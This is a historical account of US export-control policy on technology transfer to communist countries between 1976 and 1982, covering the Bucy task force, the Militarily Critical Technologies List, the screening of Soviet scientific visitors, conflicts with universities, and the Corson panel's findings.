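The subcommittees looked at every stage of a technology, from basic research to the maintenance of finished products. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered most, because a country that masters it can make the product, improve it and go on to make others, rather than having to buy each new one. The task force thought applied research might matter in a few fields, but much less than know-how overall.

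The task force named three kinds of export that carry know-how and asked officials to concentrate on them:

- **Arrays of know-how**, meaning detailed instructions for designing and making a whole range of products, together with a lot of teaching. These could transfer almost all of current American practice in a fairly short time.
- **Keystone equipment**, meaning a machine for making, inspecting or testing goods that completes a production line. If a country already has the ordinary machines and lacks only one special tester, that tester may be all it needs to start mass production.
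- **Products sold with advanced instruction** in their operation, use or maintenance, such as computers and jet engines. The know-how that comes with them is usually out of date, because it goes back to the time when engineers designed the product.

The critical know-how for jet engines lay in design and development, since the underlying science was largely public, while for semiconductors it lay in manufacturing. The airframe and instrument subcommittees stressed the experience of whole organisations, which one of them called "corporate memory". In all four industries, know-how was hard to acquire and unlikely to leak by accident, but it could be taught. A government could therefore protect most of it by controlling a small number of relationships, without stopping every journal and shipment.

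### Active and passive mechanisms

The task force therefore classified transfers by how much the giver does. In an active relationship, the giver and receiver are in frequent contact and work to improve the receiver's abilities. The receiver asks for specific information, tries it out, and returns with questions about new problems. This usually goes on for several years, until the receiver can do the work alone. In a passive relationship, the receiver gets only products or information that the giver has already made widely available.

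The task force also listed three conditions that a recipient of know-how must meet for the transfer to succeed: a clear goal with enough money behind it, competent people who will apply the technology themselves, and an industry able to supply parts, instruments and machines. It believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe met all three in the fields it had studied. This was probably too confident as a general rule, because Soviet institutes often had trouble passing new technology on to factories.

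The subcommittees rated 17 mechanisms of transfer, and the task force ranked them by effectiveness. Mechanisms ranked higher the more active the giver was.

| Effectiveness | Mechanisms, from most to least effective |
|---|---|
| High: control tightly | Turnkey factories (complete plants handed over ready to run); licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with ongoing contact; training in high-technology areas |
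| Effective | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how |
| Moderate | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
| Low: remove controls | Licences without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

Technical exchange with ongoing contact rated high in all four industries, as did turnkey factories, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. Trade exhibits rated low in all four. The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary and warned against treating it as a measurement, but it was impressed by how closely the subcommittees agreed. This agreement is weaker evidence because nearly all of the subcommittees' members came from similar companies.

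Licences appear in three of the four groups. A bare patent licence only gave permission to make something, and companies often bought one after working out the process themselves, but a licence that included years of teaching could transfer a whole technology. The task force concluded that officials should judge a deal by how much know-how it would pass on and give little weight to what the parties called it.

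The subcommittees said that reverse engineering a finished product rarely showed how to make it with current methods. Passive mechanisms could still help a follower waste less effort by showing which approaches had worked, but the follower had to spend time and money learning to apply them.

### Lead time

The task force believed controls were meant to protect lead time, the time a rival would need to reach the same capability unaided. No control could preserve a lead for ever, because the leading country has to find every improvement itself, while the follower makes its own and also picks up the leader's as they become widely known.

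Suppose American industry makes one improvement a year, while Soviet industry makes one and picks up half of another from publications and products. An American lead of three improvements will then disappear in six years, even if no American firm teaches a Soviet one. Refusing a licence early in this period could preserve a useful lead, but refusing it in the last few months would gain very little and lose an American firm a sale.

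The task force called such small, regular improvements evolutionary. When both countries were on the same evolutionary track, it wanted officials to compare what the receiver would gain immediately with what it would soon achieve anyway. They could release the technology if the difference was small. But releasing many years of improvements together could help the receiver as much as a breakthrough would.

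A revolutionary advance is a jump based on a new idea, which may take a country further than years of ordinary improvement. The task force wanted to withhold all the key elements of such an advance from communist and neutral countries and share them only with certain CoCom members. It thought this was feasible because few people understand a breakthrough at first, its owners know it is valuable, and a rival may need a new kind of experience before it can use the idea. For similar reasons, the task force expected controls to work best in fast-changing fields.

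This reasoning gave officials a good argument for lifting controls on old technology. But it also required them to predict how quickly Soviet engineers would advance without help, and to recognise a technological revolution while it was still new. The task force wanted working engineers and managers to make these judgements with help from the intelligence agencies, but gave no method for settling disagreements. It also considered vigorous research at home as important as export controls for maintaining the American lead.

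### Why promises of peaceful use were not enough

Exporters could often get a licence for a dual-use product if the buyer promised to use it only for civilian purposes. Some sales also came with safeguards. The seller of a large computer might have to keep staff on site and report each month on how the customer used the machine. For smaller computers, the seller's representative might only have to visit occasionally.

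The task force thought promises and safeguards had limited value even for products. Sellers had to report violations by their own customers, which would hurt their business, and their staff abroad had no diplomatic protection if they made accusations. Using a computer also trained Soviet programmers and managers, whatever work it did. For know-how, the task force rejected promises and safeguards altogether. American officials could inspect a machine or cut off its spare parts, but know-how could not be taken back or contained once released, and it would help the receiver make further advances.

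The government also could not rely on companies to guard their own secrets. In three of the four industries, the subcommittees consistently found some firms selling know-how that their competitors considered proprietary, in return for cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market. The jet engine industry had been the exception, but a recent incident had cast doubt on that.

### The five questions

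The licensing office received more than 200 applications a day, about 20 to 25 of which concerned communist countries. The task force complained that officials gave routine product sales as much attention as deals that would transfer know-how. It proposed five questions to identify the dangerous cases and suggested answering 90 percent of all applications within ten days.

Two invented cases show how the questions apply. In the first, an American company sells a Soviet chemistry institute a finished spectrometer, an instrument for analysing materials, with only basic instructions. In the second, a Soviet engineer spends nine months in an American university laboratory that makes experimental computer chips.

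| Question | Sale of the spectrometer | Nine months in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the product itself have significant military use? | Probably little | There is no product |
| 2. Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability? | Not in a chemistry institute | Possibly, if the visitor learns a key process |
| 3. Does the transaction involve active steps to transfer technology? | No | Yes, because the hosts teach and answer questions for months |
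| 4. Does it pass on technology in a form useful for design or manufacturing? | Very little | Yes, if the visitor takes part in making the chips |
| 5. Is the technology changing fast? | Perhaps | Yes |

Officials could approve the spectrometer quickly but would have good reason to examine the visit. Different details could reverse both results. An automatic instrument that a Soviet chip factory needed to complete its production line would be keystone equipment, while a visitor who spent the nine months on the mathematics of crystals might learn almost nothing that a factory could use. The questions therefore focus on the work a visitor will do, which is more informative than nationality or length of stay.

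The task force did not explain how to combine the answers to its questions, or how many worrying answers should lead to a refusal. None of the questions concerns what the United States would gain from a visit or lose by refusing it. This was a smaller problem for a licensing office that dealt mainly with sales, where the exporter could be expected to argue for the benefits, but nobody had the same clear financial interest in arguing for a visiting scientist.

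### What the task force said about exchanges

The task force did not study government scientific exchanges or include them in its ranking. Bucy's covering memorandum mentioned the US–Soviet joint commissions, set up under détente-era agreements, as an area of concern for which the task force had made no recommendations. The main text has only one short paragraph on the subject, which describes government-to-government exchanges as "fairly recent additions" to the mechanisms of transfer. Such exchanges had existed since 1958, so the phrase probably refers to the joint commissions.

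According to this paragraph of the report, exchanges "obviously have the potential to transfer technology". Fogleman and Viator quote the sentence as ending with "very actively", which in the task force's vocabulary would also mean effectively. The paragraph gives no example or further argument. The task force then recommended monitoring exchanges to keep them consistent with export restrictions.

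In its closing proposals, the task force asked the Defense Department to make a full study of the active transfer mechanisms that normal licensing missed and to recommend ways to monitor and control them. The study would cover government exchanges and the training of people from communist countries at leading American technical institutes and universities. It would also cover Americans who consulted for communist countries or helped run foreign firms that passed on embargoed technology. The task force warned that some of these people might not know that export law applied to them.

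The subcommittees all rated "technical exchange with ongoing contact" high for dealings between industrial firms, where both sides wanted to improve a factory. Although long scientific visits also involved the repeated contact that the task force thought important, a university host might have no manufacturing know-how to give, and might be trying only to finish an experiment. The ranking is a good reason to look closely at a long visit to a laboratory that makes things, but it is not evidence that visits in general had transferred much.

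Bucy often said that science should flow freely. He told a Senate hearing in 1977 that communist countries were already highly skilled in scientific theory and could get American science from publications and exchanges, or for the price of tuition. He said they wanted technology instead. But at the same hearing he said he suspected that Soviet students would later contact their former American classmates to gather information. He also thought the Soviet side might have benefited greatly from Apollo–Soyuz, the joint space mission of 1975. A congressional study of that programme concluded that both countries had benefited equally and that little technology had been lost.

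### From the report to the law

In August 1977 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown issued an interim policy that repeated the task force's main conclusions. The official who led the preparatory study said scientific inquiry would remain unrestricted. But Brown's policy applied to academic institutions as well as companies, and it named scientific exchanges as a form of technology transfer. The Defense Department would recommend limits on the "amount, extent or kind of interpersonal exchange" where the risk of accidental transfer was high.

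*Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Overly, 1985) reports that Brown's department defined critical technology as unpublished technical data, classified or not, that could contribute significantly to an adversary's military potential and so harm American security. As the task force had advised, the buyer's declared purpose made no difference.

The department then began to compile a list of technologies. The armed services proposed 800, which officials cut to a working list of 138. In 1978 that list filled less than three pages. Officials chose technologies whose products were part of existing or planned weapons and described the list as a set of candidates for study.

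An early test came when Dresser Industries, a Texas company, sought to supply the Soviet Union with a computer-controlled welding machine and the technical data for a turnkey factory to make oil-drilling bits. Defense officials found that the technology was not on their list and approved the licences. After public criticism, they asked Bucy to review the case and told him to consider its broad strategic impact as well as its military significance. Bucy recommended refusal. The Defense Department thought the military significance too slight to justify refusal and proposed a suspension, but President Carter let the sale go ahead.

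A Senate subcommittee praised Bucy and criticised the department for taking too narrow a view. It thought officials should have asked whether the factory would increase Soviet oil production. Bucy's objection was consistent with his ranking, which put turnkey factories at the top. But a short list was no longer possible if anything that strengthened the Soviet economy counted as military. Fogleman and Viator note that the department had no legal mandate to apply such a broad test.

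In May 1979 Congress learned that Soviet military units were using trucks from the Kama River factory, which American companies had helped build under contracts worth more than $550 million. The US government had licensed the technology on the understanding that the factory would make civilian trucks. The case supported the task force's low opinion of such understandings. It also showed the limits of American control. The Commerce Department had defended the licences by arguing that Western Europe and Japan could supply comparable technology. When the government revoked the licences for spare parts in 1980, a manufacturer in an allied country supplied similar products.

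Congress passed the Export Administration Act that September, which covered commercial goods and technology, while a separate law covered weapons. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder 1991), Congress explicitly endorsed the task force's recommendations and incorporated them into the act. The act made the secretary of defense responsible for a list of militarily critical technologies and copied the task force's three categories of export almost word for word.

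Congress also limited the list to things that the controlled countries did not have and could not in fact get from outside the United States, and whose export would permit "a significant advance in a military system". Both Congress and the Defense Department expected a short list. Representative Lester Wolff imagined that it would be "quite small". Richard Ichord, who wrote the amendment that created the list, thought that 99 out of 100 members of Congress did not understand it.

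### How the list grew

The department published the first Militarily Critical Technologies List on 1 October 1980, but the public saw only its table of contents. Officials could also control technology that was not on the list. The supporting data ran to more than 5,000 pages by 1981. By 1982 the classified list had more than 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of documentation. An unclassified version from 1986 had 243 pages.

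These figures do not all measure the same thing. The early list only named technologies, whereas the task force had asked for specific processes, machines and technical details. Those take more space to list, so a precise list can be longer than a vague one and still restrict less.

The list's contents are better evidence that it had become too broad. Representative Ed Zschau told a House hearing in 1983 that it reportedly included cigar-making machines and mattress fillers. David Wilson, who helped lead a group of university and Defense Department representatives on export controls, told the same panel that it looked like a catalogue of all the technologies in the country.

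The promised relaxation of controls on ordinary products did not follow either. In 1985, according to Wallerstein and Snyder, American companies exported about $62 billion of dual-use manufactured goods under individual licences, around 40 percent of all manufactured exports. A consultant to the National Academies estimated that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion that year.

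The historian Stefan Link, in *Roundtable XXIV-8* (Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022), contrasts the 40 percent with an estimate of 12 percent for 1966. The 1966 figure covers all exports, so the true increase may have been smaller. The list was also only one cause of the increase. The Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, considered the list inadequate and in the early 1980s refused to base its controls on it. The Reagan administration was also tightening controls for other reasons.

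Link was reviewing *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), in which Daniels and Krige argue that controlling the movement of information across borders had been central to American national security policy since the 1940s. On this view, the task force gave new emphasis to an old concern. Link reads its report as marking a brief agreement between the government and its leading contractors. By 1983 Bucy's colleagues in the semiconductor industry were attacking the whole system of export controls.

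### A flaw in the idea or in its execution?

Those who blame the execution can point to how far officials departed from the original plan. The task force had wanted to control less overall and put the effort saved into a few dangerous transactions. Congress had written limits into the law. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that developed the list, used a looser definition. A technology could qualify if an adversary lacked it and it improved the performance, reliability, maintenance or cost of a military system or a related strategic product. Fogleman and Viator point out that this could include any civilian technology that made such a product cheaper.

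Officials also abandoned the reasoning about lead time. In 1982 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said in a dispute with allied governments that the "age of the technology is irrelevant". The task force had argued almost the opposite, since a rival may be about to master an old technology without help. Perle also told Congress that officials would still have to examine, case by case, goods that were "important" but not critical. The list therefore added to the old review system it was supposed to reduce.

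But the idea also encouraged controls to grow. Words such as "critical", "strategic" and "significant" had no fixed thresholds, and allied officials joked about adding adverbs to get "very" significant and "really" critical. An official at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found it hard to name any technology without military relevance. Because every industry has know-how, an instruction to control the important part of it gave officials no clear limit.

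The claim that release was irreversible also encouraged officials to list more items. An official who wrongly left an item off the list might help the Soviet armed forces permanently, and Congress might hold hearings about it, as it had over Dresser. Wrongly including an item would burden a company or researcher elsewhere, but the task force's questions did not cover that burden, so the safest choice in a doubtful case was to add the item.

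The task force had anticipated part of this problem. It wanted advisory committees to keep the objectives up to date and each strategy to specify in advance which events would justify falling back to a weaker position. But it did not limit the length of the list, set expiry dates or require officials to justify keeping an item. Such measures would have suited its theory, which treated every technological lead as temporary.

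The list's failure is therefore stronger evidence against the task force's method of choosing what to protect than against its account of how know-how spreads. An official can distinguish active from passive mechanisms without a list of technologies, even for a single visit, by asking what the host will teach. For scientists, the lack of a clear boundary was the greater danger. The 1980 list left out university research and publications, but the law did not stop officials from applying export controls to them.

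## Screening Soviet visitors and the dispute with universities, 1980–1982

In 1980 American officials began applying export controls to scientific meetings, and soon tightened the conditions for visits to universities. At the same time, political protests were ending many of the exchanges.

### The break of 1980

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended talks on a new exchange agreement. Weeks later, in January 1980, the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov from Moscow to Gorky. A week after that, Representatives George Brown and Harold Hollenbeck introduced a resolution calling for a one-year halt to official and non-essential visits by Soviet scientists. It also asked American scientists to postpone such trips to the Soviet Union, but left the decision to their consciences. At a hearing recorded in the U.S. Congress's *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), Brown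 warned against ending exchanges permanently and said he wanted to continue them with Eastern European countries, which had not taken part in the invasion.

The council of the National Academy of Sciences voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, workshops and new projects with the Soviet Academy for six months, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). Some of the three opponents apparently wanted a stronger protest, such as a year-long suspension. The first meeting cancelled was a laser conference at the University of Arizona for 20 Americans and 15 Soviets. The council said it saw no long-term benefit in adjusting exchanges "to every political action and reaction", but its members had repeatedly asked it to act.

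The council did not stop visits by individual scientists. The Soviet Academy nominated 25 scientists in 1980, and individual exchanges were still going on in January 1982, although James Phillips of the conservative Heritage Foundation wrote in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986) that the US academy cancelled its exchange programme in 1980. IREX also reduced its programme. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan let the agreements on science and technology, space and energy lapse.

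These were protests against Soviet conduct and did not depend on evidence that the United States had lost technology through exchanges. But they removed one reason for approving doubtful visits, which was to support détente. According to Phillips, an interagency group found late in Carter's presidency that officials had approved many joint projects because they helped détente, not for their scientific value.

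### How a visit was screened

When American government money paid for a long visit, officials received the nominee's proposed programme well before he or she was due to arrive.

The Committee on Exchanges (COMEX), a committee of the intelligence agencies, had advised the State Department since the mid-1950s. Other departments interested in the visits also attended its meetings. The CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), a secret report to the Senate, describes how COMEX estimated what each country might gain or lose in science and technology, and what American intelligence might learn from the exchange. The committee also suggested ways to limit visits and alerted the licensing offices if a visitor's programme might involve an export of technical data.

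COMEX could only advise the State Department, which could approve a visit, refuse it, or ask for changes, such as removing a factory from the itinerary or limiting the visitor to theory. Officials usually preferred to ask for changes rather than refuse a visit.

The department then needed the host's help because it had nobody in the laboratory. In September 1981 one of its exchange officers wrote to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota about Qi Yulu, a Chinese visitor interested in software. The letter, which the National Academies reprinted, asked the university to restrict what Qi did there. The Commerce Department had made a similar request to Cornell in autumn 1980 about an Eastern European engineer. Physics Today reported in June 1981 that Cornell would have had to guarantee that the visitor learned only what was already public. It would also have needed a licence to discuss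 any government- or industry-sponsored research. Cornell thought this unfair to the visitor and hard to enforce, and withdrew the invitation.

Officials had even less control over privately financed visits, which were increasing. Travel limits on Soviet visitors were hard to enforce, and no such limits applied to Eastern Europeans.

CIA director William Casey told the Senate in 1981 that government departments were not making the best use of intelligence on technology transfer. He put COMEX under a new Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee, which covered trade and espionage as well as exchanges. Wallerstein traces the change to a recognition during the Carter administration that the intelligence agencies were poorly equipped to judge what the United States would gain or lose by admitting a scientist.

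### How many visits caused concern

In 1982, Deutch and colleagues published the main figures on COMEX's work. The committee formally reviewed about 7 percent of the programmes it screened and judged that the rest posed no significant problem. Of the programmes it reviewed, it found significant technology-transfer problems in about a third (roughly 2 percent of all those screened) and "some" concerns in perhaps half. Most of the visits that raised concerns went ahead with a modified programme or itinerary.

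Other officials gave much higher figures. Carlucci of the Defense Department discussed two programmes in his January 1982 letter in *Science*, which the CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982) reprints. That April, the CIA published its own figure for IREX in an unclassified white paper, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

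| Visits covered | Number | What officials concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Everything COMEX screened | Per 100 proposals | About 2 serious problems; 3 or 4 of some concern |
| IREX young scholars, in each of two recent years | 50 | More than a third completely unacceptable; many others needed changes |
| Soviet Academy nominees, 1980 | 25 | 11 risked a significant loss of critical technology; 14 raised lesser concerns |

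These figures can all be right, because COMEX screened far more than long scholarly visits. It also screened official delegations, commercial visitors and cooperative agreements, and it covered China and Eastern Europe as well as the Soviet Union. A third of the IREX proposals is about 17, and the academy's 11 nominees bring the total to 28 serious cases a year. If those were a little over 2 percent of everything COMEX screened, it screened about 1,200 proposals a year. That is plausible, since several thousand Soviet citizens came to the United States each year on some kind of exchange. However, the officials may not have used the same standard for each programme.

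The low overall rate therefore understates how often long laboratory visits worried officials. All of these figures are predictions of risk made before the visitor arrived, and they do not measure how much technology the United States lost. The subpanel thought losses through visitors had been limited partly because the government screened them. This supported keeping the screening, but it also gave universities a reason to question the need for further restrictions.

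### Sergei Gubin at Michigan

Carlucci's most striking example was Sergei Gubin, who came to an American university in 1976–77 through IREX. Gubin studied fuel-air explosives, weapons that spread a cloud of fuel in the air and then detonate it. His professor advised the US Navy on such weapons. During his stay, Gubin ordered many documents on the subject from the National Technical Information Service, a government office that sells research reports to the public. Carlucci wrote that Gubin then went back to developing fuel-air weapons in the Soviet Union.

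Two other accounts support the story, but neither is clearly independent. Phillips identifies the university as Michigan and says that Gubin came from a Moscow institute known for training military researchers, but Phillips relied on Carlucci's letter. The CIA described an unnamed Soviet scientist who had managed to get assigned to fuel-air explosives work in the white paper reprinted by the Congressional Research Service. It wrote that he "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons, which Carlucci had stated as fact.

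Neither Carlucci nor the CIA explained what Gubin learned in Michigan that he did not already know and could not have bought from the documents office. If he was already developing these weapons, he was unusually able to use anything new he learned. The case is good evidence that screening in the 1970s was weak, since it let a probable weapons researcher spend months with a Navy consultant in the same field. It does not show how much the Soviet weapons improved because of his visit.

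Carlucci also described the visit of Kirill Rozhdestvensky, who came from a shipbuilding institute in Leningrad. American officials learned only several months after he left that his research paper dealt with aircraft that fly just above the surface, which the Soviet armed forces had been trying to build for years.

### The bubble-memory conference

In February 1980 the American Vacuum Society was about to hold an international conference on magnetic bubble memory, which stored data in tiny magnetised areas of a thin film. Five days before the meeting, the Commerce Department told the organisers that export controls could apply to the talks, according to the Physics Today article *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting*. Organisers and speakers who broke the rules risked heavy fines and up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from the Soviet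 Union, Hungary, Poland and China. Other foreign participants had to sign a promise not to "re-export" what they heard.

The same month, according to Wallerstein, the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists who planned to attend a larger meeting on laser fusion. He treats both decisions as part of the hardening of policy after the invasion of Afghanistan. Carlucci gave another reason, writing that officials had discovered that György Zimmer, a Hungarian physicist, had passed on to the Soviet Union what he learned about bubble memories on frequent visits to American laboratories. Both explanations could be true, since the invasion may have made officials more willing to act on the discovery. But Carlucci gave no details of what Zimmer had passed on, and closing a conference did not address the laboratory visits that, by his account, had caused the alarm.

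The society also doubted that conferences were a serious risk. Physics Today reported its argument that companies rarely revealed detailed manufacturing methods at meetings, because they wanted to keep them from competitors, and that other useful results would soon be published anyway. John Vossen, a former president of the society, warned that meetings would "dry up" if the government made scientific societies act as "cops and censors".

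The definition of an open meeting caused further trouble. The Commerce Department considered a meeting open if anyone could attend and the speakers had published their material or were going to. FBI agents questioned the organisers of the society's national symposium in autumn 1980 about whether it qualified. The symposium went ahead because the society published its proceedings, which it did not do for most of its other meetings. In April 1981 the physicist Norman Ramsey asked Reagan for a clearer definition, and for rules that held individual speakers responsible instead of the organisers.

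The controls affected American speakers more directly in August 1982, when the Defense Department blocked papers at an optical engineering symposium in San Diego on less than ten days' notice, citing the presence of Soviet and other foreign scientists. Authors withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers.

### Nikolay Umnov and Stanford

Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics specialist, planned to spend three months in the United States under the interacademy exchange. In December 1981 the National Academy of Sciences passed on the State Department's conditions to Stanford, Wisconsin, Ohio State and Auburn universities. The conditions limited him to discussing the theory of how robots move. They barred him from visiting companies, seeing research on production, and having any contact with work funded by the Defense Department, including unclassified work. The Associated Press's *Universities Rebuff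 State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982) adds that he could not see robots' control units or learn programming techniques.

Stanford refused to enforce the conditions. Its vice provost, Gerald Lieberman, said that thousands of scholars visited the open campus each year and that policing them would disrupt research. Bernard Roth, the professor who was to host Umnov, said that Americans had learned much of their robotics from the Russians and that the field's military uses were very small. Wisconsin then refused as well. At Ohio State, where Umnov was to spend six weeks, Robert McGhee was willing to enforce the conditions for two or three days but no longer. A host can hardly accompany a visitor for six weeks, so the long stays that most worried officials were also the hardest to supervise.

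John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, disagreed with his university. In comments on the Associated Press story, he argued that Soviet robotics was mostly behind, except for walking machines, and that robots did have military uses. He thought Stanford could easily leave a few sensitive projects off Umnov's schedule and tell the researchers it had done so. He acknowledged that someone might still talk too freely over coffee, but thought this would probably give the State Department most of what it wanted. McCarthy also pointed out that Stanford already planned to give privileged access to companies that paid for its new electronics centre.

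The two sides then came close to an agreement. In February the State Department offered to let Umnov see research "intended to result in openly available documents" or meant for lectures and seminars, though he still could not visit companies. Stanford accepted, as Senger reported in *State Dept.'s Restrictions Hinder Visit by Scientist* for The Harvard Crimson. These terms were much easier to apply because they closely matched what a university normally did. But the department later refused Umnov a visa, according to a newspaper article in the CIA's files, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*. This probably explains why Wallerstein wrote that the universities and the government never found a compromise.

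### The universities' argument

The universities had begun to protest a year before the Umnov case. In December 1980 the director of the Pentagon's programme on very fast computer chips suggested that export controls might be applied to unclassified research results. According to Physics Today, his office preferred that only American citizens take part in basic research. In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California wrote in protest to the secretaries of state, defense and commerce.

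The presidents argued that the government could contain such research only by classifying the whole programme, which would defeat its purpose. "The science underlying high technologies cannot be put back into the bottle," they wrote. Most universities had decided that secret research was incompatible with their work, and many scientists would change fields rather than accept such limits on their research and teaching. The Pentagon would then lose the researchers it needed to stay ahead.

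This argument was strong against controls on basic research on American campuses, but weaker against limits on what a particular Soviet visitor saw. A Pentagon task force under William Perry, a former defense official, later drew a similar distinction. It recommended no controls on basic research in the chip programme, export controls on work with commercial value or distinct military sensitivity, and classification for purely military technology.

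William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, defended the exchanges more broadly. The Pentagon's 1981 booklet *Soviet Military Power* had criticised them, along with scientific conferences and open publication. Carey replied that American military power depended on open science and would shrink if new knowledge were kept secret. He said the exchanges had also shown Americans how good Soviet scientists were in fields such as metallurgy, theoretical physics and cancer research, and that nobody wanted to include security-related fields.

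### The government's argument

*Science* printed Carey's letter and Carlucci's reply on 8 January 1982. Carlucci also said he favoured exchanges in basic science. He and Carey mainly disagreed about whether the actual exchanges were still in basic science.

Carlucci argued that the Soviet Union sent experienced specialists to acquire knowledge its factories lacked. Until a few years earlier, most Soviet participants in IREX's programme for senior scholars had done very basic research, and officials had not objected. Now nearly all proposed subjects with military uses, such as infrared detectors and materials for making semiconductors.

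He also gave examples of unequal exchange. Under the energy agreement, the Americans had delivered a large magnet and details of equipment for generating electricity from hot, electrically conducting gas, but the Soviets had not sent the data they promised on geothermal energy and energy resources. In another programme, an American government scientist stopped a proposed exchange on how metals stretch and break because the work had military uses. Soviet scientists later got the information through a new project on corrosion.

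The examples support Carlucci's claim that the exchanges were often unequal, but an unequal exchange does not necessarily help the military. The subpanel expected the Soviet Union to learn more because American science was better in most fields, and it found the flow of knowledge much more balanced among senior scientists. The corrosion project also shows that banning a topic may achieve little if the same knowledge is available under another heading.

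Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, proposed a different remedy at the association's annual meeting that month. He suggested that scientists voluntarily submit research to government agencies for review before publication. Inman had previously directed the National Security Agency, which already had such an arrangement for cryptography. Authors who disagreed with the agency's comments could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency and three by the president's science adviser. Cryptography was a small field with one obvious reviewer, so the scheme would have been much harder to apply to electronics or materials science.

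Inman did not oppose exchanges as such. Phillips notes that in 1983 Inman said they supplied American intelligence and diplomacy with specialists who had direct experience of Soviet society. In February 1982 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Corson panel to weigh the evidence on both sides.

### What the intelligence agencies knew

Deutch and colleagues reported that a senior intelligence official, apparently Inman, had publicly estimated that Soviet and Eastern European intelligence services were involved in about 70 percent of the acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. By the same estimate, most of the remaining 20 to 30 percent came through legal purchases and open publications. Direct exchanges of scientists and students accounted for a very small percentage, and the subpanel agreed with that assessment.

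The official did not explain how to count acquisitions, and a missile design matters more than a sales brochure. The categories also overlap because some exchange scientists had intelligence tasks, which the subpanel found were more common among scientists than among Soviet exchange visitors in general. The estimate is therefore best read as a rough ranking, with espionage and illegal trade far ahead of scholarly visits.

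The CIA's white paper of April 1982, as reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, supports the same ranking. The agency attributed the "overwhelming majority" of militarily significant acquisitions to the intelligence services. Its most detailed cases involved spies and trade. William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defence company, sold more than 20 highly classified reports to a Polish intelligence officer for $110,000. Soviet factories legally bought American grinding machines to make the precision bearings used in missile guidance, and front companies bought equipment for making computer chips. The only individual case from a scientific exchange was the fuel-air explosives case.

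The CIA still considered exchanges dangerous, because Soviet organisations combined what they learned from different sources. A visiting scientist might find out which American process worked best, and an intelligence officer could then try to steal the machine used for it. The agency also reported that since the late 1970s Soviet collectors had paid more attention to universities, where new technologies appeared before anyone had recognised their military uses and controlled them. By this reasoning, exchanges could account for more of the future losses than the small share they had accounted for in the past.

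The CIA's public paper of April 1982 described the Soviet visitors with more confidence than the secret documents behind it. *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications*, in a secret version from February, stated that analysts suspected many visitors of being associated with classified work at home. In April the agency told the public that many were connected with such work. In February it wrote that Soviet candidates had proposed militarily useful research "in recent years". In April it wrote that they had nearly always done so, "from the beginning", although Carlucci had said that one IREX programme used to consist mostly of very basic research. The agency may have had new evidence, but it published none.

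The agencies also knew little about what happened after the visitors went home. In October 1981 the CIA told the Senate that it had only recently begun to study the military value of the technology the Soviet Union had obtained, and that direct military uses were hard to confirm. The subpanel added that intelligence officers had concentrated on espionage and illegal trade and had not specifically studied losses through open scientific communication. They might therefore have missed losses through journals and conferences. Visitors from communist countries were an exception because COMEX had watched them for more than 25 years. The agencies' failure to trace a military loss is therefore better evidence about visits than about open science as a whole.

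## The Corson report of 1982 on open science and security

Dale Corson's panel had about six months to decide whether open science was strengthening the Soviet armed forces and what the government should do about it. In its report, published on 30 September 1982, the panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of militarily useful American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. The panel proposed keeping most university research free of controls and placing limited restrictions on a small class of sensitive work.

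### The panel and its briefings

The academy and Defense Department officials agreed on the study in March 1982, and the department helped pay for it. The Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee's *NAS Study* (1982), a note to Admiral Inman at the CIA, includes a draft of the panel's instructions. According to the draft, officials had evidence that access to unclassified research had notably strengthened the Soviet military. The final instructions were to examine how far Soviet military programmes had used American research, with a suggestion to look closely at two or three fields, such as cryptology, very fast computer chips and artificial intelligence. The panel ultimately used microelectronics as its main example of a sensitive field.

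Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the 19-member panel. According to his *What price security?*, it included a former under secretary of defense, a former director of the National Security Agency, four executives of high-technology companies and six current or former university presidents. Twelve members came from universities, which had the most to lose from new controls. But several of the professors had held senior government posts, and the panel's conclusions were unanimous.

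Every panel member had at least a secret clearance. The whole panel heard three secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, and the National Academies list Inman and the chairman of COMEX, the agencies' committee on exchanges, among those who briefed it. A subpanel of six members with the highest clearance then met twice more with intelligence officials, on 5 May and 21 June. It set its own agenda and wrote a classified memorandum, which it also published in an unclassified version. The subpanel examined only what had already happened, and did not consider whether looser or tighter controls would have changed the losses or what the exchanges had done for American science.

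### What the panel found

The losses from all sources were serious. The Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of machines for preparing the silicon wafers used to make chips. It had also acquired missile guidance parts, machine tools for cutting ships' gears, and furnaces for making titanium plate large enough for submarines. The intelligence agencies thought the chip-making equipment and processes, if combined, could meet all Soviet military needs. The National Academies panel accepted that such acquisitions had improved Soviet weapons, helped Soviet engineers counter Western weapons, and saved hundreds of millions of dollars in research. It also judged that much of the transfer had done little harm, because the technology had little military use or the United States was not its only source.

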